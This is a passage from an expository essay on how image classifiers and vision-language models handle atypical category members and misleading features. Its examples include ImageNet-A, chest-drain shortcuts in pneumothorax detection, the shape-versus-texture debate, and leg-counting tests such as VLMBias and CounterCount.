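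Natural categories also have many more features than artificial ones. Two features that are each present or absent give four combinations, so an experimenter can withhold one and train on the rest. Twenty such features give 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or just over a million, and 100,000 photographs cover less than a tenth of them. A real training set therefore omits most combinations, and nobody has chosen which ones. Some of the missing combinations may never occur, but others, such as an unusual breed or an uncommon form of a disease, will eventually appear when the classifier is used.

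## Tests on unusual real cases: odd objects, rare scenes and medical scans

Researchers can also test a trained classifier on real but atypical members of a category, such as strangely shaped cars or X-rays of patients who haven't yet had the usual treatment. These tests involve categories and networks that people use. But researchers don't control how the unusual cases differ from the ordinary ones, so a classifier may get them wrong for reasons other than relying on typical features.

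### Strange cars and chairs

Saleh, Farhadi and Elgammal (2013), in *Object-Centric Anomaly Detection by Attribute-Based Reasoning*, collected pictures of abnormal objects by searching Google and Yahoo for words such as "weird" and "unusual" plus an object's name. They removed duplicates, irrelevant results and poor-quality pictures. Only six kinds of object yielded at least 100 pictures each (aeroplanes, boats, cars, chairs, motorbikes and sofas), and the collection has 617 pictures in total.

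Workers on Mechanical Turk then said whether each object looked normal, chose its category from the six and rated possible reasons for its strangeness. Odd shape was the most common reason in every category. The workers agreed much more about whether an object was abnormal than about what it was. Saleh and colleagues therefore accept that some pictures have no single correct answer, and compare their classifier with the spread of people's answers.

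An older type of detector, which looks for an object's parts in a flexible arrangement, classified 9% of the abnormal pictures correctly. Guessing among six categories would give about 17%, but the comparison is rough because a detector may find nothing.

The researchers' own method estimates 64 visual attributes of an object, such as having wheels or being made of wood, and picks a likely category. It then replaces any attribute values that are surprising for that category with the category's average, and classifies the object again. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between its answers and people's, from 47.3 to 38.5. The method decides by an object's ordinary features, so a classifier can get better at atypical members of a category without using a definition.

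In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) tested five convolutional networks on the abnormal pictures and on new pictures of ordinary-looking objects. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories.

| Network | Errors on ordinary objects | Errors on abnormal objects |
|---|---|---|
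| AlexNet | 49.5% | 75.0% |
| OverFeat | 45.4% | 75.6% |
| Caffe | 51.9% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16 | 44.0% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 43.7% | 76.4% |

VGG-19 made fewer mistakes than the older AlexNet on ordinary objects but slightly more on abnormal ones. The researchers say that people classify the abnormal pictures correctly, but they didn't measure this, and the workers in the earlier study had disagreed about the categories. Some of the networks' errors may therefore be on pictures that people would also disagree about.

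The same researchers then retrained AlexNet to sort only the six categories. A separate program scored how typical each training picture looked, and the researchers multiplied the picture's loss by a function of that score. In the two-feature classifier from learning theory, giving atypical examples extra weight at first has an effect like raising their share of the training set, so it should help with atypical members. Extra weight on typical examples should do the opposite.

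| Pictures given more weight | Accuracy on abnormal objects | Accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 83.5% |
| Random | 66.5% | 83.8% |
| Typical | 68.6% | 79.9% |
| Atypical | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Both extremes | 71.5% | 83.5% |

Extra weight on either atypical or typical pictures helped, so we can't tell from the improvement which kind of feature the network came to use. The differences are also small. With 617 test pictures, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about two percentage points, and the researchers tried more than a dozen weighting schemes. When they used a smaller training set of 4,950 pictures, giving extra weight to both the most typical and the most atypical pictures raised accuracy by about 8 points on abnormal and ordinary objects alike, which looks more like better training in general than a move away from typical features.

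### Photographs chosen because a network gets them wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a network's mistakes to find difficult photographs. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet categories and deleted any that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or for which its confidence in the right category was above 15%. For dragonflies, this filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925. A limit on repeated kinds of mistake left 1,452, and the researchers chose 80 of these by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

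These pictures were selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so its failure on them is expected. DenseNet-121's result is more informative because that network played no part in the selection. It got only about 2% of the pictures right, while ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on standard pictures of the same categories. If the two networks made independent mistakes, DenseNet-121 would still have scored about 90%, so they must share many weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of the pictures, which suggests that most are still recognizable to people.

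Some mistakes arose because the networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Others arose because they extended "tricycle" to bicycles and circles, or relied heavily on colour and texture. One network labelled different frames of the same swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, among other things. Many ImageNet-A pictures show an ordinary animal or tool in an unusual setting, so the dataset tests reliance on surroundings as well as on the object's typical features.

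A companion collection, ImageNet-O, is closer to a set of look-alike non-members. Its 2,000 pictures come from outside the standard 1,000 categories, but ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to one of those categories. For example, ImageNet has a category for triceratops but not for *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which appears in ImageNet-O. The networks' confidence scores separated these pictures from members of the standard categories little better than chance. However, a standard classifier has no "none of these" output, so it can reject a picture only by assigning low confidence.

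The 2% score on ImageNet-A is out of date for large models. In 2021, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures from the web, already classified about three-quarters of ImageNet-A correctly. *IronViT* (2026) compares recent image models on ImageNet and four harder variants, including ImageNet-A. PE-Core and SigLIP2, which also learned from pictures paired with text, had the best average scores. But some networks still score very low. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), a network trained in the ordinary way scored 1.9% on ImageNet-A, and guidance from a language model during training raised this to at most 2.9%.

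It isn't clear that the large models succeed by using defining features. They may have trained on many pictures similar to those in ImageNet-A, although training on ten times as many labelled pictures raised the accuracy of 2019 networks by less than 10%. The photographs in ImageNet-A were also selected because one old network misclassified them. Selecting photographs that a current model misclassified would produce a different collection, and that model would score close to zero on it.

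ObjectNet avoids this kind of selection. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) explains that Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects with varied backgrounds, angles and viewpoints. ObjectNet has 18,574 pictures in the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet. The best networks at the time did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

A chair photographed from below may still be a typical chair, so this drop reflects more than atypical members. Clutter explains a good part of it. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that networks did 20–30% better when they were given only the part of the picture containing the object. A gap of at least 15% between ImageNet and ObjectNet still remained. Some of the objects look very different from typical members of their categories, but rotation, viewpoint and partly hidden objects also contribute to the remaining gap.

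### The leopard-print sofa

A leopard-print sofa has one of the leopard's most typical features without being a leopard. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) reported that CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, classified a picture of one as a jaguar. Services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google also misclassified it. Khurshudov had rotated the sofa by 90 degrees for some of these tests, which may have contributed to those failures.

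Khurshudov's explanation is that a leopard's outline changes with its pose, while its spots are visible in almost any photograph. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it can classify leopards well by adding up matches for the spots. ImageNet also includes jaguars and cheetahs, whose spots differ from a leopard's, so the pattern helps a network tell the three cats apart. Spotted sofas are too rare for this reliance on spots to cause many errors in training.

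The sofa looks less like a leopard than a bat looks like a bird. It has no head, tail or paws, and would score low against a list of leopard attributes like those Rosch and Mervis's students made for vehicles and fruit. A network that judged by overall resemblance to typical leopards should therefore reject it. The mistake suggests that CaffeNet relied on one typical feature and largely ignored the rest.

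The same picture would be a poor test of current models. It has been on the web since 2015, along with an explanation of the trick, so both may be in a model's training data. A correct answer would show little about how the model classifies other patterned furniture. A better test would use new photographs of many objects, each in an animal-print version and a plain one.

### Agreement with human typicality ratings

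Some studies compare a network's scores with people's typicality ratings instead of counting its mistakes. For *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) chose eight ImageNet categories, including bananas, coffee mugs and teapots, and found 16 new pictures for each. Thirty people rated the pictures for typicality using Rosch and Mervis's instructions. The researchers also ranked the pictures by the scores that three convolutional networks gave the correct category.

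The average rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.67 for OverFeat and AlexNet, 0.63 for GoogLeNet, and only 0.28 for a simpler classifier based on hand-designed image features called SIFT. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.92 with each other, which is roughly the highest score a model could reach. Agreement with people increased from layer to layer inside the networks. It also varied widely between categories. For OverFeat, the correlation was 0.82 for bananas and 0.38 for teapots, though with only 16 pictures a correlation of 0.38 could easily be due to chance.

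People found spotless yellow bananas more typical than other bananas, whereas OverFeat scored a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. People also found bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, but OverFeat ranked them the other way round, perhaps because ImageNet has few pictures of bed pillows. What is typical for a network depends on its training pictures, which may not match what people see at home.

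In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) extended this kind of work to 42 networks. They developed methods for finding each network's most and least typical examples of a category, and concluded that the networks have a human-like sense of typicality. The networks include both convolutional networks and vision transformers, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a particular architecture.

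A network that produces such results may still have learned the definition, since people who know what an odd number is also rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. Rank correlations also don't measure where a network sets its cutoff, so two networks can rank triangles exactly as people do even if one accepts every triangle and the other rejects the thin ones.

Lake's pictures also all showed members of their categories, so the study didn't test whether a network would accept non-members that look like members. A low correlation wouldn't be good evidence that a network uses the definition either, since the SIFT classifier had the lowest correlation and relied on the crudest features.

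Even for the typicality effect, a correlation can't separate the features a network has learned from the way it compares them. In *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, Inbar and Golan (2025) address this by pairing vision transformers trained on five different tasks with three models of a category's structure, including one that compares a picture with the category's prototype and one that compares it with stored examples. If one structure fits people's ratings better than another across all five kinds of training, the better fit is more likely due to the structure than to the features.

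### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse partly or completely. On an X-ray, the main sign is the edge of the lung standing away from the chest wall. Doctors often insert a drain, a tube that lets the air out, and it is usually easier to see than the edge of the lung. Hospitals also take X-rays after treatment, so many positive X-rays in a training set show a drain. The drain is therefore typical of these X-rays, although a patient can have a pneumothorax without one. The atypical cases are untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

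Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a reproduction of CheXNet, a well-known classifier, trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain, so the researchers measured its performance separately for cases with and without drains. They used the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen positive X-ray gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

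| Positive X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, where a category contains unlabelled subgroups and a good average hides poor results in one of them. They found drains in 80% of the positive test X-rays. If all three AUCs used the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC would be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, which is higher than the reported 0.87. A share of 59% would fit. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used other labels for the same collection, in which 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women with a pneumothorax had a drain. The exact proportion is therefore uncertain, but drains are common by all these figures.

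The lower AUC for untreated patients doesn't prove that the network relies on drains. Doctors may drain large pneumothoraces and only monitor small ones, in which case the untreated cases would be harder to see.

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, had data that deal with this objection. They tested CheXNet on X-rays from a Munich hospital, where annotators had recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether there was a drain. Between 72% and 76% of the patients had drains whether the pneumothorax was small, medium or large, so size can't explain a difference between the groups. Of the 4,782 X-rays without a pneumothorax, 627 also showed a drain. These are look-alike non-members, and they allow two informative comparisons:

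| Positive X-rays | Negative X-rays | AUC, depending on size |
|---|---|---|
| Without a drain | With a drain | 0.48 to 0.59 |
| With a drain | Without a drain | 0.80 to 0.88 |

The first row contains only conflict items. A network that detected only drains would have an AUC near 0 in that row and near 1 in the second, while a network that ignored drains would have similar AUCs in both. CheXNet's results fall between these two patterns.

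A small calculation suggests that the effects of pneumothoraces and drains on the network's score cancelled out in the first comparison. Rudolph and colleagues instead say that drains completely eliminated the network's ability to detect even large pneumothoraces. The calculation assumes that the scores in every group are normally distributed with the same spread, and that a pneumothorax raises the average score by *p* standard deviations and a drain raises it by *d*. The AUC is then Φ((*p* − *d*)/√2) in the first row and Φ((*p* + *d*)/√2) in the second, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. AUCs of 0.50 and 0.85 give *p* = *d* = 0.73. On these assumptions, a drain raised the score about as much as the disease did.

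From the same numbers, the predicted AUC is Φ(0.73/√2) = 0.70 when no X-ray shows a drain. Rudolph's team also had 563 upright X-rays from an emergency unit, all free of tubes, and CheXNet's AUC on those was 0.72. The match may be partly luck, since the patients and their positions were different.

On the same emergency X-rays, radiology residents reached an AUC of 0.96 and residents from other specialties reached 0.84. People could therefore detect the untreated cases, which makes it less likely that CheXNet failed because the X-rays lacked the necessary information. However, senior radiologists set the correct answers by reading the same X-rays, which probably favoured the radiology residents.

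### Pointing out the defining feature

A label indicates only that an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, not where it is. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) also outlined the gap between the lung and the chest wall in the training images, so their networks had to learn to locate the gap as well as classify the X-ray.

| Positive training X-rays with an outline | AUC for cases without a drain | AUC for cases with a drain |
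|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

With outlines for every positive case, the difference between the two groups shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The remaining effect of drains was strongest for gaps under 1 cm, many of which were too small to outline. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the second network also trained on X-rays from other hospitals, and 3.4% of its training data came from the hospital that supplied the test. The quantity of data was not the reason, since the second network trained on fewer pictures than the first (75,067 against 112,120).

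Researchers can also remove the typical feature from the data. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded every X-ray with a drain and marked the position of each pneumothorax. Both systems had AUCs above 0.94. Networks can therefore learn to detect the condition itself. But the test X-rays had no drains either, so the results don't show how the systems would classify an X-ray of a patient who has a drain and a fully expanded lung.

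### Heart-monitor wires

Olesen and colleagues trained new networks on two public collections and found that the networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images showing a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Drains also explained much of the difference in the networks' AUCs between men and women. In one collection, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When the researchers made drains equally common in both groups, the AUCs no longer differed significantly.

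They found another possible case by looking for groups of X-rays on which a network did unusually well or badly. Their method groups X-rays that produce similar activity near the network's output, so nobody has to guess beforehand which feature matters. They applied it to atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, and checked 100 X-rays from each of the best and worst groups. Many showed wires from an electrocardiogram (ECG), which monitors the heart.

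| X-rays | With ECG wires, best group | With ECG wires, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| No atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

We would expect this pattern if the network treated wires as a sign of atelectasis. Nearly all the healthy X-rays in the worst group showed wires, and so resembled X-rays of atelectasis. The evidence is weaker than for drains, because patients on a heart monitor may differ from others in many ways that also affect an X-ray. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled the wires themselves. They present the wires only as a possible explanation for the differences between men and women.

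### Other reasons for failing on unusual cases

A network may do badly on atypical members simply because they are often rare and it has seen few examples, but rarity isn't always the problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The network's AUC was 0.98 for abnormal X-rays showing metal hardware, such as surgical implants, though these made up only 11% of the abnormal images. For degenerative joint disease, which was present in 43% of them, the AUC was only 0.76.

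The joint disease was harder to see, and many of its labels were wrong. A radiologist found that only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease were labelled "abnormal", so a network that recognised the disease in the others would have been scored as wrong. Visibility also mattered for a hip fracture network, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that subtle differences in how a machine takes an X-ray can lower a classifier's accuracy without appearing in the patient's records. Comparing accuracy between patients grouped by age, sex or diagnosis wouldn't reveal such a problem.

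Each of these explanations calls for a different control:

| Possible reason for the failure | Control |
|---|---|
| Few such cases in training | An equally rare group that has the typical features |
| Hard to see | People's accuracy on the same pictures; groups matched for size |
| Poor picture or unusual view | The same object in an ordinary view; pictures cropped to the object |
| Wrong label | Independent evidence, such as a CT scan |
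| Pictures chosen for a network's mistakes | Separate results for pictures that did not fool it |

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) uses two of these controls. It shows each computer-rendered object upright and rotated, without a background, so the object stays the same when the pose changes. The network EfficientNet had misclassified half of the rotated pictures, which could make networks in general look worse than people. The paper therefore also compares people and networks on the half that EfficientNet had classified correctly.

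Medical researchers can use similar controls. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that take both images and text. The main test uses ChestX-ray14, whose labels come from written reports, so the researchers repeat it on a collection in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax. They also sample the same mix of diagnoses and labels for each group of patients, so that differences in illness aren't mistaken for differences in how the model treats the groups.

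Testing non-members that look like members helps rule out explanations that the other controls leave open. Rarity or poor visibility could explain why a network gives a low score to an untreated pneumothorax, but neither readily explains why a drain raises the score of a patient without a pneumothorax. Wrong labels might explain it, because, as Rueckel and colleagues note, a patient with a drain may still have a little air around the lung that doesn't show up on the X-ray. Some of the apparent non-members may therefore be members. A CT scan could settle most of those cases, but no equivalent test exists for the strange cars and chairs, because their categories depend on what people call them, and the people in the study disagreed.

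## Edited images: changing or removing one feature at a time

Patients with a chest drain differ from other patients in more than the drain, so comparing their X-rays can't show what the drain alone does to a network's score. A researcher could instead take one X-ray, paint a drain into it and run the network on both versions. The two kinds of comparison measure different things:

- difference between natural groups = effect of the feature + effect of whatever accompanies it
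- difference between edited versions = effect of the feature + effect of any traces the editing leaves

Editing gets rid of the accompanying differences, which are often large and unknown, but adds a problem of its own.

### Cat shapes in elephant skin

For years, the best-known evidence about what image classifiers rely on came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might do badly on any drawing. The researchers therefore used images that had both features, with the shape of one kind of object and the texture of another.

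They did this with style transfer, which adjusts a picture until it matches one image in layout and another in texture. Let *F<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) be the response of a network's filter *i* at position *p*. To copy the layout, the method matches these responses position by position. To copy the texture, it matches the sums

*G<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *F<sub>i</sub>*(*p*)*F<sub>j</sub>*(*p*),

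which record how strongly two patterns occur together but not where. A cat photograph and a patch of elephant skin then give a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

The experiment combined 160 photographs of objects from 16 categories with 48 textures to make 1,280 images. Animal textures were mostly skin or fur, while textures for man-made objects were often many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly. People saw each combined image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The figures below leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

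| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

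Training on ordinary ImageNet does little to make a network learn shape. A modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary pictures. For pictures with painted textures, the figure was only 10%, even after the network was trained on them.

### Problems with the conflict images

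Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the picture. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

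In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. Some people in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the shape because it was the only thing they could recognise.

The shape-to-texture ratio also does not show how often a network recognises either one. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same ratio as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The ratio also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs answer with any label, the networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30% for the same images. Of the answers that matched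 either shape or texture, about 16% matched shape in the first case and 40% in the second.

CNNs' answers still match texture more often either way, so these criticisms don't change the direction of the result for CNNs, but they do make its size hard to trust. The first pair of figures also means that about three-quarters of the unrestricted answers matched neither source.

### Taking one feature away

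When shape and texture conflict, a network might follow texture even if it doesn't need texture to recognise ordinary pictures. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into tiles and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall arrangement, while a 6 × 6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shapes. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names.

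The table gives accuracy on the edited pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
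| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape reduced performance the most in every row, and the researchers concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Better training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained in that condition, and CLIP's results were close to the human results throughout. A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 pictures with high confidence, so they were easy and probably typical examples. The same networks could depend on other features when classifying atypical ones.

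The pattern changed with the subject of the images. ResNet-50s trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, except those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture than the others did. This makes sense because colour carries diagnostic information in skin photographs and stained tissue, and fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

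### Why the two designs can disagree

A conflict test measures which feature determines the network's classification when two features indicate different categories, and a suppression test measures how much the network relies on each one. The two tests can give different results for the same network. Suppose a network gives a category 3 points if the texture fits and 2 points if the shape fits, and chooses the category with the most points. Cats and foxes both have fur, and elephants don't.

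| Picture | Cat | Fox | Elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with its shape removed | 3 | 3 | 0 | Cat or fox |
| Cat shape with elephant skin | 2 | 0 | 3 | Elephant |

This network prefers texture in a conflict but does worse when it loses shape, because only shape distinguishes a cat from a fox.

The edits may also differ in strength. By Burgert's own measurements, shuffling the tiles of a 6 × 6 grid removed about 82% of the shape score, while the smoothing filter removed only about 48% of the texture score. The two scores aren't on a common scale, so making the percentages equal wouldn't help. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shifting a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape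 scores, although the object remains just as recognisable.

Their alternative is to measure how much an edit blurs the distinctions between categories. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and compute *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

1 − *J*<sub>edited</sub> / *J*<sub>original</sub>.

Jiang and colleagues compared the effects of blurring images and smoothly warping them, at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring. The researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

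I'd put less weight on the matching than the reversal suggests, because they also changed the edits.

Warping replaced the shuffled tiles, and an ordinary blur replaced the filter that keeps edges. At one fixed setting, without any matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blurring and 72.3% under warping. Ordinary blur also softens outlines, so part of the loss may be due to changes in shape. The damage measure fits up to 512 components to the same 800 pictures it then evaluates, so some of the measured separation between categories may come from chance details.

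It therefore remains unclear whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture, and the answer seems to depend on how the images are edited. There is stronger evidence that training changes the balance between the two, since Geirhos's and Burgert's groups both shifted it without changing the architecture.

Neither answer would show that a network had learned what defines a cat. A statue can have a cat's shape without being a cat, and a cat is still a cat after its fur is shaved off. If ancestry defines cats, shape and texture are both just correlates of it. A cat shape with elephant skin also differs from the penguin and bat conflict items because it has no correct label, and Geirhos's team told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The experiment compares which correlate people and networks rely on, and shape may well be the more reliable one. The network trained on painted textures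 did better with almost every kind of distortion the team tried, apart from blurring.

### Five-legged mammals and four-eared rabbits

Other researchers edit a picture of a familiar thing to give it the wrong number of parts, then ask a vision-language model to count them. These models take pictures and text and answer in words. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind, VLMBias, which includes 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, along with altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards.

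All five models tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05% across seven subjects and 2.12% for animals' legs. The seven-subject average falls to 11.4% without the yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing. Across all seven, 75.7% of the answers were what would normally be correct, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo that had four.

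Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the background prompts the models to give the usual answer. But familiarity can't explain all the mistakes. The researchers also drew grids in which one cell broke a pattern they had invented, and the models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time. Some pictures were also hard for people, whose scores under time pressure ranged from about 45% to 96%.

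In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty in counting. They made 554 pairs of pictures, mostly with small counts, such as a parrot with two legs and the same parrot with four. An image generator produced both versions, and people checked them. Each question had four possible answers, including the true count and the usual one.

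| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |

The human figures are majority votes among 25 people who had passed a screening test, so they overstate how well one person would do. If 25 people were each right 70% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The screening required a score of at least 87.5%, so each person was probably right much more than 70% of the time, but the models' figures did not benefit from a majority vote.

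The models gave the usual count in 77% of their errors, compared with the third expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. They gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of those with a part added, so they apparently overlook a missing part more easily than an extra one.

### What the wrong count implies about categories

A classifier estimates the category from what a picture shows. The counting mistakes run in the opposite direction, with the model recognising a dog and then filling in a feature that dogs typically have, such as four legs. Classification depends on P(dog | picture), while the counting shortcut uses P(four legs | dog), so a model could assign categories perfectly and still make this mistake.

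A five-legged dog is an atypical dog, and a model that calls it a dog is right. This doesn't show that the model uses a definition, because the animal still has the fur, snout and posture of an ordinary dog. The model's wrong leg count shows that once it has categorized the animal, what it has learned about that category can override what is in the picture, but not that it identified the dog by its typical features.

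One question in VLMBias, which for the animals was "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", comes closer to testing a defined category. The number of legs determines membership, so a five-legged puma looks like a member but isn't one. Across all seven subjects, accuracy on questions of this kind fell from 100% for original pictures to 25.11% for altered ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so something was leading the models to the wrong answer. They may have judged by overall resemblance, or recognised a puma and inferred that it had four legs. Either way, they didn't properly use the feature that decides the answer.

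Altered logos raise a similar issue. If a company's logo must have three stripes, a version with four looks like the logo but is not the logo, and calling it the company's logo would get both the category and the number of stripes wrong.

### Whether the models see the extra leg

A model might answer "four" because the fifth leg never registered, or because it registered and had too little influence. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the parts that process the picture, and it reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting. The information therefore seems to get that far. If the classifier trained on both altered and unaltered pictures, though, it could have picked up traces of the editing instead of the legs. (The evidence from inside networks needs this sort of caution generally.)

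Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of getting the models to use what was in the picture. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name wasn't what prompted the usual answer. Other changes helped a little:

| Change | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 4.3 points |
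| Letting the model reason first (four models) | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to be counted (14 models) | 3.3 points |

The gain from blurring supports the idea that recognising the animal contributes to the mistake, but all these gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people. The warning also makes it less likely that the models had interpreted the question as being about parrots in general.

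Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to a model's next step. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, they received 19.6% more. This could just mean that some pictures were easier and their parts stood out more, so the researchers also increased the attention to those parts directly. They added log *α* to the parts' attention scores, which multiplies their weights by *α* before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. They used *α* = 2 or 3, and in some versions also hid the rest of the picture from selected parts of the model.

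All 14 models improved, although the pictures contained no new information. This is causal evidence that the models already had some of the information they needed but underused it. The average gain of 3.3 points, which the researchers describe as an upper bound, is probably too high because they tried 12 settings for each model and reported the best.

### Scores of newer models

Newer models have improved on some of these tests. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0% on the VLMBias game boards and 12.1% on the logos, while GPT-5.2 scored 35.7% and 33.1%. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects benchmark results, lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on VLMBias as of October 2026. That figure is second-hand and may come from different test conditions. The VLMBias pictures have been public since 2025, so a high score could partly reflect training on them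 or on similar ones.

The more recent CounterCount tested 16 models on ordinary and altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller open model, scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. The main test switched reasoning off and allowed only short answers, so these scores may understate what the models can do in normal use.

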